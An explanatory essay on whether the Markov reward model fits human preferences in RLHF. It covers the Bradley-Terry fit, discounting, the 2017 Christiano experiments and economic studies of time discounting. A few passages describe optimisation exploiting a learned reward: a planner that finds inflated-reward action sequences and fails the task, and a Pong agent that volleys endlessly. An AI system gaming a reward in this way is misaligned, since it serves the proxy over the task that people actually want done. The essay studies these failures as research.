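# Can Human Preferences Be Modelled as a Markov Decision Process in Learning from Human Feedback?

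## What the assumption says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error and needs a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going after each action. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a program that computes one for cleaning a table or answering a question tactfully. Researchers therefore show people examples of behaviour, usually two at a time, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. The system then trains on the fitted reward.

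When a person chooses between two video clips, they give a single answer about dozens of separate moments. Turning many such answers into a numerical reward for each moment requires a theory of how people judge a stretch of behaviour. Most of the field uses the same theory, taken from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. The theory is simple and at best roughly true of people. It takes both experiments and mathematics to work out how inaccurate it is and how much the inaccuracy harms the learned reward.

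### Markov decision processes

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists six parts of a Markov decision process (MDP). For a robot vacuum cleaner, the states s are the situations it can be in, defined by where it is, how much charge it has and which patches of floor are dirty. The actions a include driving forward and returning to the dock. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number, such as +1 for picking up dirt or −1 for hitting a chair leg. The last two parts are a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay.

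Under the Markov assumption, the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward has the same restriction, though some authors also let it depend on the next state. A collision therefore gets a reward of −1 whether it is the robot's first of the day or its fortieth. If the fortieth should get a larger penalty, the designer has to add a collision count to the state. Without the count, the reward the designer wants is non-Markovian because it depends on earlier collisions.

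A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a continuous stretch of one, often a clip lasting a second or two. The return of either is the sum of its rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 1 every step counts equally, while with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a trajectory never ends. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes expected return. In RLHF the engineers know most of these parts, or can observe them by running the system, but they don't know the reward function R.

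### Fitting a reward to choices

The usual bridge from choices to rewards is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to deep neural networks and short video clips, and it remains the common choice; *PrefMoE* (2026), a recent method for learning from unreliable raters, uses it unchanged. Write R(A) for the summed reward of segment A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

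P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, and 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in ratings predicts the chance of a win.

The fit goes like this. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to every step of both segments. The program adds the rewards up, puts the two sums into the formula, and reads off the probability of the choice that the person actually made. It then computes the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons:

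loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A) ]

where μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ for a tie. If the formula gave A a probability of 0.73 and the person did choose A, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss; if the person chose B, it adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network until the total is as low as it will go. Nobody ever scores a single step. The step scores come out of the fit because similar moments turn up in many segments, each time in different company.

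The S-shaped logistic curve is a separate assumption. It follows if each person perceives the two sums with random, Gumbel-distributed errors and picks whichever looks larger. Other curves are possible, and Kaufmann and colleagues review several, along with a coefficient for how reliable a rater is. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. All of these choices concern errors in comparing the two sums. The Markov decision process comes in through the sums themselves, which can stay the same when the curve changes.

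The claim in this literature is that people choose as if they had a Markov reward function and summed it over each segment, not that a person is literally an MDP. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reward function, which represents what the person wants, from the preference model, which describes how the person turns those wants into a choice between two clips. A researcher can be wrong about the preference model even when the person does have a Markov reward function.

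### Four claims in one sum

Packed into R(A), the summed reward of a segment, are four claims:

1. The state holds everything about the past that bears on the person's judgement.
2. The person's verdict on a segment is the sum of the rewards of its steps.
3. Time enters the sum, if at all, through one constant discount factor.
4. Only what happens inside the segment counts.

People can violate any of these while respecting most of the others, and the remedies differ, so it pays to take them singly.

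The claim about the state often fails for technical reasons. For example, a single frame of a ball game does not show which way the ball is moving. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in their Atari experiments by making the reward a function of the last four frames, and they noted that in general it could depend on the whole sequence of observations. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish two kinds of missing information. The first is a feature of the environment that the person can detect but the recorded state omits. The second is the person's own state of mind, as when a viewer annoyed by an early collision marks down everything afterwards. More frames or better sensors help with the first kind but do little for the second.

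Adding up rewards is a strong assumption because it implies that a good step has the same value whatever surrounds it, and that enough good steps can offset any bad one. Suppose a robot carries a tray of glasses for ten steps, earning +1 on nine of them and −5 on the one where it drops a glass, for a total of 4. A slower robot that earns 0.3 on every step and drops nothing totals 3, so the formula gives the first robot a 73% chance of being preferred. A larger penalty for the broken glass could reverse this ranking, but in a long enough segment, good steps could still offset any finite penalty. No finite penalty can therefore represent the preferences of a person who judges a performance by its worst moment.

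The formula can still describe a rater who judges by the worst moment if the state includes memory. If the state records the worst moment so far, and each step's reward is the change in that worst moment's score, the rewards sum to the rater's verdict. The claim that raters add up rewards is therefore meaningful only once the state is specified, and we can't tell from choices alone whether a rater is adding over a richer state or doing something other than adding.

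Papers differ on whether to discount rewards within a segment. The 2017 formula does not. Christiano and colleagues note that this can be read as assuming the person is indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that an explicit or inferred discount would also be reasonable. According to *SP3O* (2026), a method that learns from segment comparisons without a reward model, most existing work follows the undiscounted version. But *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) defines a segment's value as its cumulative discounted reward, and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any discount factor from 0 to 1. The undiscounted version is the special case where the discount factor γ is 1, so both versions exclude a person whose weights fall steeply at first and slowly later, or who gives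 extra weight to the end.

The standard model counts only the rewards within each segment. In chess, if the only reward comes with the result, every segment from the middle of a game has a reward sum of zero. The formula then predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer a segment in which a player wins the opponent's queen and one in which she loses her own, but no one who knows the game would choose that way. Partly for this reason, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object to the standard model and propose using regret instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. *SP3O* also notes that people may prefer one of two segments with equal sums because it ends in a better position.

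The plain sum seems to remain in use mostly because it is convenient. A reward model can compute it directly from the two segments, without estimating what would happen next, and much software and research already builds on it.

### One pair of segments, three predictions

A small example shows how much the weighting of time matters. Segment A has rewards 0, 0, 3, with the good outcome at the end, and segment B has rewards 2, 0, 0, with a slightly less good outcome at the start. These rewards stay fixed throughout the example.

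| How the viewer weights the three steps | Total for A | Total for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Discount of 0.8 from the start (1, 0.8, 0.64) | 1.92 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Discount of 0.8 back from the end (0.64, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 1.28 | 0.85 |

A viewer who weights all steps equally clearly prefers A. A viewer who discounts later steps is nearly indifferent but leans towards B. A viewer who has half forgotten the opening by the end of the clip gives later steps more weight, and so prefers A more strongly than the unweighted sum predicts.

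A reward model has to infer rewards from choices. Suppose the viewer discounts from the start and chooses A 48% of the time, and the researcher fits an undiscounted sum. If other comparisons have already fixed the opening reward at 2, the fit will put the closing reward at 1.92, when the true figure is 3. The estimate of what the viewer values now includes the effect of how the viewer weights time. For the forgetful viewer, the fit underestimates the opening reward instead. If the closing reward is fixed at 3, the fit puts the opening reward at 1.28, when the true figure is 2.

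The wrong formula can reproduce the choices exactly when there is one pair of segments, but usually not when there are many. The same state may come first in one segment and last in another, so it would need a reward of 3 in one and 1.92 in the other. A Markov reward function gives each state only one value, so the fitted reward is a compromise that depends on how the researchers happened to cut the segments.

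### Two jobs for the discount factor

The letter γ has two uses in this literature. It can describe how a person weights the steps of a segment when choosing, and it can set how far ahead the system looks when it later trains on the learned reward. *VARP* (2025), which takes its comparisons from a vision-language model, discounts rewards by γ in its training objective but adds them without a discount in its choice formula. This combination is consistent. It assumes that the rater weighs all moments of a clip equally and that the system should still value earlier rewards more than later ones.

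The discount factor used in training, γ, can change behaviour even when the learned reward is exactly right. Suppose the system can choose between A and B. With γ = 1, their returns are 3 and 2, so the best policy takes A. Below a γ of about 0.82, the best policy takes B instead. At γ = 0.8, for example, the returns are 1.92 and 2. Engineers do not always choose γ to reflect what people want. Knox and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning algorithms tend to need a discount factor lower than the task's true one in order to work.

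Knox and colleagues suspect it is best to use the rater's own discount factor both to fit the reward and to train on it, though they call their guidance speculative. But nobody can observe a rater's discount factor, and it may not be constant, since psychologists and economists have long found that people do not typically discount exponentially. Comparisons of single-step segments cannot reveal it either, however many are collected, because the factor drops out of the choice formula.

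### Three senses of accuracy

Whether a false assumption makes the learned reward inaccurate depends on what "accurate" means. Papers in the field use the word, or a similar one, in three senses.

A reward model may accurately predict choices that it has not seen. This is the easiest thing to measure, by holding back some comparisons and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the option that the person chose. The resulting figure tells us about the people but is only a loose guide to the system that will train on the reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the human judge and the others as imperfect copies of it. They compared each copy's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement a language model achieved by optimising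 against that copy. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the language model picked the best-scoring of several answers, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for those correlations, but models of similar accuracy did lead to quite different results. *R-Align* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.37, on one benchmark, which is less surprising because its models all scored within a narrow range, between 73% and 76%.

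*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds a theoretical reason for the looseness by proving that a more accurate reward model can be a worse one to train on. A reward model can rank every pair correctly yet give nearly equal scores to everything the untrained system is likely to produce. The system then improves slowly because it has almost no gradient to follow.

Accuracy can also mean recovering the reward function itself, but comparisons cannot determine that function uniquely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, states that they can identify at most differences in reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit the same data, even with infinite data, and argue that this is harmless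 if they all lead to the same result in use. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, defined a distance between reward functions, ranging from 0 to 1, that ignores such harmless differences. Applying it requires the true reward or a good substitute, so it is mainly useful in benchmarks and simulations.

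Some ambiguities in the reward are harmful. Adding 2 to the reward of every step doesn't change the predicted choices between equally long segments, because the addition cancels out when there is no discount. But Knox and colleagues show that a constant shift can change the best policy in a task that ends on reaching a goal. If the reward is −1 per step, the best policy reaches the goal as quickly as possible, but if adding 2 makes it +1, the best policy never reaches the goal.

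The last sense, and the one that matters to users, is that the reward produces good behaviour when a system optimises it. The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe what it does. Gleave and colleagues find two faults in this test. A sound reward can fail it if training goes badly, and a bad reward can pass. For example, suppose the user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the system has learned the order A, C, B. It correctly chooses A whenever A is available, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the outcome the user likes least.

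All three senses give different results for the viewer who discounts by 0.8 from the start of a clip, and whose closing reward the undiscounted fit put at 1.92. The fitted reward predicts that viewer's choices between the two segments perfectly, but it is more than a third too low as an estimate of the closing reward. A system that trains on it without a discount will take the course with the early reward of 2, though the other course is worth 3 under the viewer's true rewards. That is what the viewer wanted if they really do care less about what comes later, but it is a mistake if their attention merely sagged towards the end of the clip. The recorded choices would be the same in either case.

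## Comparing video clips of games and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues introduced the summed-reward model to deep reinforcement learning, using clips too short for a viewer's attention to lapse. Other researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons, but on simpler tasks, and one closely related earlier paper had tested its method only on simulated answers. The 2017 experiments used neural networks, paid contractors, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

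The paper says that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one segment to another whenever the first segment's rewards add up to more. If such a reward function exists, a system trained on the person's answers should earn a high total under it, and the paper measures success by that total. The experiments do not directly test the assumption that such a function exists.

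### Acting, asking and fitting

Three processes run at the same time. The system acts in its environment and improves its policy using the current estimate of the reward. The program cuts pairs of clips from that behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The program also refits the reward model to the person's answers, which changes the reward used to improve the policy. Collecting comparisons throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, one system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so it played endless volleys.

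The contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then watched two clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds each. They could choose either clip, declare a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discarded the pair. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The reward was the average of the normalised outputs of three predictors, each fitted to its own random resample of the answers. The program asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The 10% allowance for random answers keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so a mistaken answer that contradicts a reward difference of 10 adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10.

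Christiano and colleagues also altered the tasks. They removed the penalty for large torques from the original robot rewards because nobody can see torque in a video. They also removed endings that depend on behaviour, such as stopping the episode when a robot falls over, because an ending reveals information about the goal. As a side effect, adding a constant to the learned reward could no longer teach a system to prolong an episode.

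### Human labels against synthetic ones

For comparison, the researchers replaced the person with a program that adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger sum. These synthetic labels follow the summed-reward model by construction, so only the runs with human labels can provide evidence on whether people's preferences follow it.

On the eight robot tasks, training with 700 labels worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Training with 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than using the true reward, perhaps because the fitted reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they worked clearly better. The instructions for Ant asked raters to prefer an upright robot, and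 this proved more useful than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 labels per game, human labels mostly worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game confuse people. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning with the A3C algorithm. A system exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any reward, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

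Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average three or five. One author supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks. The paper attributes the weaker Atari results with human labels to labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work. A wrong assumption about how people weigh the moments of a clip could also weaken the results, and the experiments can't separate this cause from the other three.

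The measure of performance is also open to question. The charts score every system on the task's built-in reward, so a rater who wants something else will look like a poor rater. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found that hand-written rewards for drone stunts agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, report a similar gap for two of the robots from 2017. On pairs of 200-step segments, crowd workers' labels matched the ranking by true reward 73% of the time for the running cheetah and 64% for the hopper.

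Better agreement does not guarantee a good reward either. Bakshi and Bose labelled clips of a robot arm opening a drawer themselves, without knowing the true scores, and when they expressed a preference it matched the true ranking almost 98% of the time. They then fitted a reward to 300 of these pairs and used it in a planner, a program that tries out many action sequences and favours those with the highest predicted reward. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the planner searched gently but in none of 20 when it searched hard, because the harder search found sequences whose predicted reward was too high. The system failed even though the summed-reward model described these raters well, so a policy's success or failure is only weak evidence about whether the model is right.

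### What the instructions asked for

The contractors' instructions, printed in the appendix to the 2017 paper, do much to make the assumption true. Raters were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. In the Atari games, they were to ignore how the player had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. If the player was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play. A rater who follows these instructions ignores what happened before the clip and what might happen after it, as the formula assumes.

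Some instructions even covered how to combine moments. For a robot arm reaching for a target, raters were to judge being near for a while and far for a while as worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A sum can express this if the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Two steps at distances of 0 and 2 then give a total penalty of 4, while two steps at a distance of 1 give 2. The rule is therefore compatible with the formula, but it means the researchers supplied part of the rater's method of judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later studied steering raters towards a chosen preference model.

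The Enduro raters seem to have looked ahead anyway, since closing in on a car is worth little unless the player then passes it. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency more directly in *STAIR*. They cut 20-step clips from expert demonstrations of a robot arm opening a window and asked people which clip did more to achieve the task. People clearly favoured later clips. Luan and colleagues explain this as a higher reward for later stages, which a Markov reward can represent. People may instead have been judging how close each clip left the robot to success. The regret model does no better here, because an expert's decisions are close to the best possible at every stage, so it predicts a near tie.

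### Why short clips hide discounting

Christiano and colleagues put their caveats about memory and discounting in two footnotes. For memory, they suggest a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step. In their Atari experiments, however, each reward is computed from four frames, which span only about a quarter of a second of play. For discounting, they suggest inferring the person's own discount function, which would have been very hard with these clips.

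The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and the Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. To save labour, Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips in that proportional range.

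The table gives the weight of a reward after various delays for four imaginary raters, all far more impatient than most people. Two discount exponentially. The other two discount hyperbolically, giving a reward a weight of 1/(1 + k × delay), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

| Rater | 1.5 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, half weight at 1 minute | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
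| Hyperbolic, half weight at 1 minute | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Exponential, half weight at 10 seconds | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Hyperbolic, half weight at 10 seconds | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

At five minutes the curves are far apart, but at 1.5 seconds the two raters who reach half weight at one minute are indistinguishable, and both are close to not discounting at all. Suppose one clip has a reward of 3 at its start and the other has a reward of 3 at its end. The undiscounted formula predicts an even split. The exponential rater with a half-weight delay of one minute would choose the early reward about 51.3% of the time, and distinguishing this rater from one who doesn't discount would take several thousand comparisons of exactly this kind. The robot tasks used 700 human comparisons of all kinds. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences*, puts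 the feedback behind its best-known result, a simulated robot doing backflips, at 900 bits. That is little feedback for learning what a backflip looks like, and it leaves very little for estimating a discount curve.

The discount used to train the policies was much steeper, at 0.995 per step for the robots and 0.99 for Atari. The researchers kept to settings already known to work in ordinary reinforcement learning. At 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in 69 steps, or under 5 seconds of play. For the robots, this takes between 3.5 and 14 seconds, depending on the task. The formula for choices gives the first and last steps of an Atari clip equal weight, while the training objective gives the last step 79% as much weight as the first. The 2017 paper offers no evidence that any rater discounts at the training rate or any other.

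Even if the raters did discount that steeply, the learned reward would probably still have been usable, because the program cut the clips at random. Most states can appear near the beginning of one clip and near the end of another, so the fit gives each of them roughly its true reward times the average weight of a step. In a 60-step clip with a discount factor of 0.995, this average is about 0.87. Shrinking every reward to 87% of its size does not change the best policy, and the program rescaled the rewards anyway. Real clips are messier, but random cutting should remove most of the distortion. This averaging doesn't help when an event always falls at the same place in a clip, as reaching the goal does when people compare whole episodes.

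Short clips are also a weak test of whether people add up rewards. A second or two of an Atari game often contains only one notable event, and sometimes none. If one clip shows the player shooting an enemy ship and the other shows no notable event, a rater who adds up the rewards will choose the first clip, and so will a rater who remembers only the best moment. Clips with several good and bad events are needed to tell these raters apart.

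The experiments show that a Markov reward fitted to quick judgements of brief clips was good enough in practice to train systems on difficult tasks, including some, like the backflip, for which nobody had a reward function. DeepMind (2017) reported that in some cases 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough. These results gave other researchers a good reason to adopt the method, but they are weak evidence that the same formula works for clips that last minutes.

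### The formula in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers adopted the 2017 method. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), added expert demonstrations and applied the method to nine Atari games. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) still call the 2017 version the standard formulation. They say most methods follow it closely, adding only ways to ask fewer questions or train better policies.

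*UBP2* (2026), which chooses what to ask by planning, and *PrefO2O* (2026), which transfers preferences from recorded data to live training, both sum rewards without a discount. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) defines a decision process with a discount below 1 but leaves the discount out when adding up a segment's rewards. Merk and colleagues do the same in their work on drones. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the undiscounted sum to self-driving cars, with annotators choosing the more ethically appropriate of two drives. The sum is an awkward fit here because enough considerate driving can make up for one dangerous manoeuvre.

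Other papers include a discount. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes in its theoretical analysis that people compare discounted returns. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* also writes a discount, but it may be little more than notation, since the paper cites the 2017 work as precedent and describes its own network as adding up features step by step. Muslimani and colleagues use a plain sum in their standard fit and rank segments by discounted return in their proposed alternative, so the two fits, as written, differ in how they treat time as well as in their loss function.

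A few papers change more than the weights. In *SP3O*, a segment's score is its discounted reward plus an estimate of what the policy shown would earn from the final step onward, so a better final position raises the score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead of short segments, on the grounds that labels based on summed rewards do not match what people choose. This makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit.

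Discounting matters most when the clips are long. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people compared 350 pairs of complete drives by a simulated off-road robot and gave reasons such as safe clearance or a smoother path. The paper's formula for their choices includes a discount γ, and the only value it lists is 0.9. At that rate, the first seven steps carry more than half the weight of a 50-step drive, and the last step counts about 0.6% as much as the first. A rater who cares about clearance is unlikely to overlook a near miss because it came at the end. The paper's ablations vary the reason labels and the smoothing of the reward, but not γ.

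## Choosing between sooner and later rewards

Researchers who learn rewards from comparisons rarely measure how much their raters discount later rewards. Economists and psychologists have measured this for decades, mostly by asking people to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Many of the results conflict with a constant discount rate, but researchers still disagree about why, and it is far from clear that the results apply to someone comparing two video clips.

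### The discounted-utility model

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that a person values a stream of consumption by adding up the utility of each period, with a weight that shrinks by the same proportion for every period of delay:

U = u(c₀) + γu(c₁) + γ²u(c₂) + …

Here cₜ is what the person consumes in period t, u is the satisfaction it gives, and γ equals 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate. If the rate is 25% per period, γ is 0.8. This formula is the return of a Markov decision process in different notation. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) equates the discounting used in reinforcement learning with Samuelson's model.

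Samuelson did not offer his discounting model as a description of people. He called the assumption behind it "completely arbitrary", as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) note in their review, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from axioms, without arguing that it was psychologically plausible. Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like the formula for compound interest, according to the review.

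Besides a constant discount, the model assumes that utilities add up over time and that what a person consumed yesterday doesn't affect what they want today. Samuelson doubted the last assumption too, since drinking wine yesterday can affect whether someone chooses wine or milk today. An MDP can handle this by including yesterday's drink in the state.

A constant discount keeps plans consistent. Adding the same delay to two rewards multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order cannot change, and a plan that looks best on Monday still looks best on Friday unless the person has learned something new. The economist Robert Strotz recognised in the 1950s that a person who applies any other discount curve afresh each day will revise some of their plans. A constant discount is also useful in reinforcement learning because it lets a policy choose the best action from the current state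 without tracking how much time has passed.

### A reversal that no constant discount allows

The table applies the hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + k × delay), to three choices that a person makes today. The person's k is 0.2 per day, which is very steep but makes the arithmetic easy to see.

| Choice | Present value of 100 | Present value of 110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100 | 91.7 | 100 |
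| 100 in 5 days or 110 in 6 days | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days | 14.3 | 15.3 | 110 |

Each choice offers 10% more for waiting one extra day. The first day of delay cuts a reward's weight by 17%, which is more than the extra 10% can make up for. Going from 30 days to 31 cuts it by less than 3%, so the later reward has more weight despite the delay.

No constant daily discount factor γ can produce both the first choice and the last. Preferring 100 now to 110 tomorrow requires 100 > 110γ, so γ must be below 0.909. Preferring 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days requires 110γ³¹ > 100γ³⁰. Dividing both sides by γ³⁰ gives 110γ > 100, so γ must be above 0.909. Replacing the amounts with the utilities u(100) and u(110) leads to the same contradiction, so a different reward function does not help.

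We can conclude that after 30 days this person will abandon the plan to wait and take the 100 only if we assume they restart the curve each day, with the new day as zero. Frederick and colleagues point out that people in the experiments showing such reversals made both choices at the same time, and that researchers seem to have assumed people would later change their minds.

### Payments now and payments later

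In one study in the 2002 review, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These imply annual rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so no single rate fits all three. A hyperbola fits better, but not exactly, because the k that matches each answer falls from 0.33 per month to 0.19 and then to 0.05. Other experiments in the review found reversals like the one in the table, in people and in pigeons.

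Some of the evidence that people grow less impatient as delays lengthen is weaker than it looks. Frederick and colleagues plotted estimated discount factors from many studies against the delays the studies used. Impatience fell as delays grew, but once they dropped the studies with delays of a year or less, the correlation was almost exactly zero. Daniel Read offered a different explanation for the pattern. He measured discounting over 24 months and over the three eight-month stretches within it. The three stretches had about equal rates, so there was no sign of impatience declining with time, but together they implied more discounting than the single 24-month interval. People may discount more in total when an interval is divided, which no discount curve of any shape predicts.

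Discounting also depends on the size of the reward. Thaler's respondents were indifferent on average between $15 now and $60 in a year, which implies a rate of 139%, but also between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, which implies 29%. Both delays are one year, so a discount curve over time cannot explain the difference by itself.

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) tested for several of these patterns by giving 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices, with the amounts scaled to local incomes. Americans, for example, chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Someone who took the $500 but would wait from the end of the first year to the end of the second for the same extra $50 counted as present-biased. This and three other departures from the discounted-utility model appeared in every country, at overall rates between 13.8% and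 40.1%. The highest rate was for discounting gains and losses differently, which is unrelated to the shape of the discount curve.

Fewer than 40% of the participants made the reversal in the table. The others may not have discounted at a constant rate either, because a person who always takes the earlier payment never reverses, and the test cannot show whether that person's discount rate is constant. This may be why Ruggeri and colleagues found less present bias in countries with high inflation, where people had a stronger preference for money now. Differences between countries accounted for only 8% of the variation in present bias, so most of the variation was between people within the same country.

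### Work instead of money

Money is a poor way to test how people choose between sooner and later rewards. People can borrow or save, so a choice between two payments may reflect their bank's interest rate, and someone who doubts that the experimenter will pay next month has good reason to take the cash today. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, note that when experimenters control carefully for trust and convenience, inconsistency over money nearly disappears on average. They therefore tested choices about unpleasant work, which people can't save or borrow as they can money.

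The experiment ran for seven weeks with 102 participants at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants copied lines of blurred Greek letters and cleared rows in Tetris, with each task taking a little under a minute. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks, at several exchange rates between sooner and later work. In the second week, when the work was due, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. One decision from the two weeks then took effect. Everyone who finished received the same $100 in the last week, so the timing of the work did not affect their pay.

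The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week when they planned ahead, but 24.1 when the day came, a drop of 9%. Augenblick and colleagues summarise this with a model that economists often use in place of the hyperbola. It multiplies everything after the present by an extra factor, β, and discounts at a constant rate after that. A β of 1 means full consistency. The estimate was 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money among largely the same people. When the experimenters later offered a free way to make the earlier plan more likely to bind, 59% took it, and those who had put off work tended to want it.

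This design directly tests whether people change their minds, because the same people answered again a week later. The effect is modest, but it may be an underestimate because each choice in the Berkeley experiment had only a chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then just before the work was due, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect.

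### Impatience or difficulty

A person who picks $50 today over $60 in a year may care less about next year. They may also find the comparison hard and settle on a rough answer. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) separates these two explanations with a task that has the same arithmetic as discounting but no waiting. Participants valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% and paid immediately, instead of $50 paid in 12 months. This task has a correct answer, about $30.60, and any other answer loses money.

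People showed the hyperbolic pattern even in the task without delays. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. With real delays, implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. Without delays, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 additional rounds of shrinking, or 86% as much. The same 500 people did both tasks, and their answers to matching questions had a correlation of 0.34.

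In a further experiment, 645 people said how sure they were of each valuation and answered some questions twice. When people were certain and consistent, their impatience declined with delay only a tenth as fast as in the other decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors account for at least 90% of the decline. That conclusion is probably too strong, since people who are certain and consistent may differ from others in ways unrelated to error. But when the researchers deliberately made the problems harder, for example by writing $40 as a sum to be worked out within 25 seconds, the pattern grew stronger. Repeating the experiment with real food-delivery vouchers instead of hypothetical payments gave similar results.

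Complexity does not explain everything. When Enke and colleagues moved two payments four to six months into the future without changing the gap between them, people became more patient by about 4 percentage points. This comparison is like the one between 100 and 110, and here the task without delays gave the opposite result. The effect was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers. Difficulty seems to explain most of the curve's shape, while a small preference for the present remains. The Berkeley estimates fit this reading fairly well, since they also compare the same gap with and without an immediate option.

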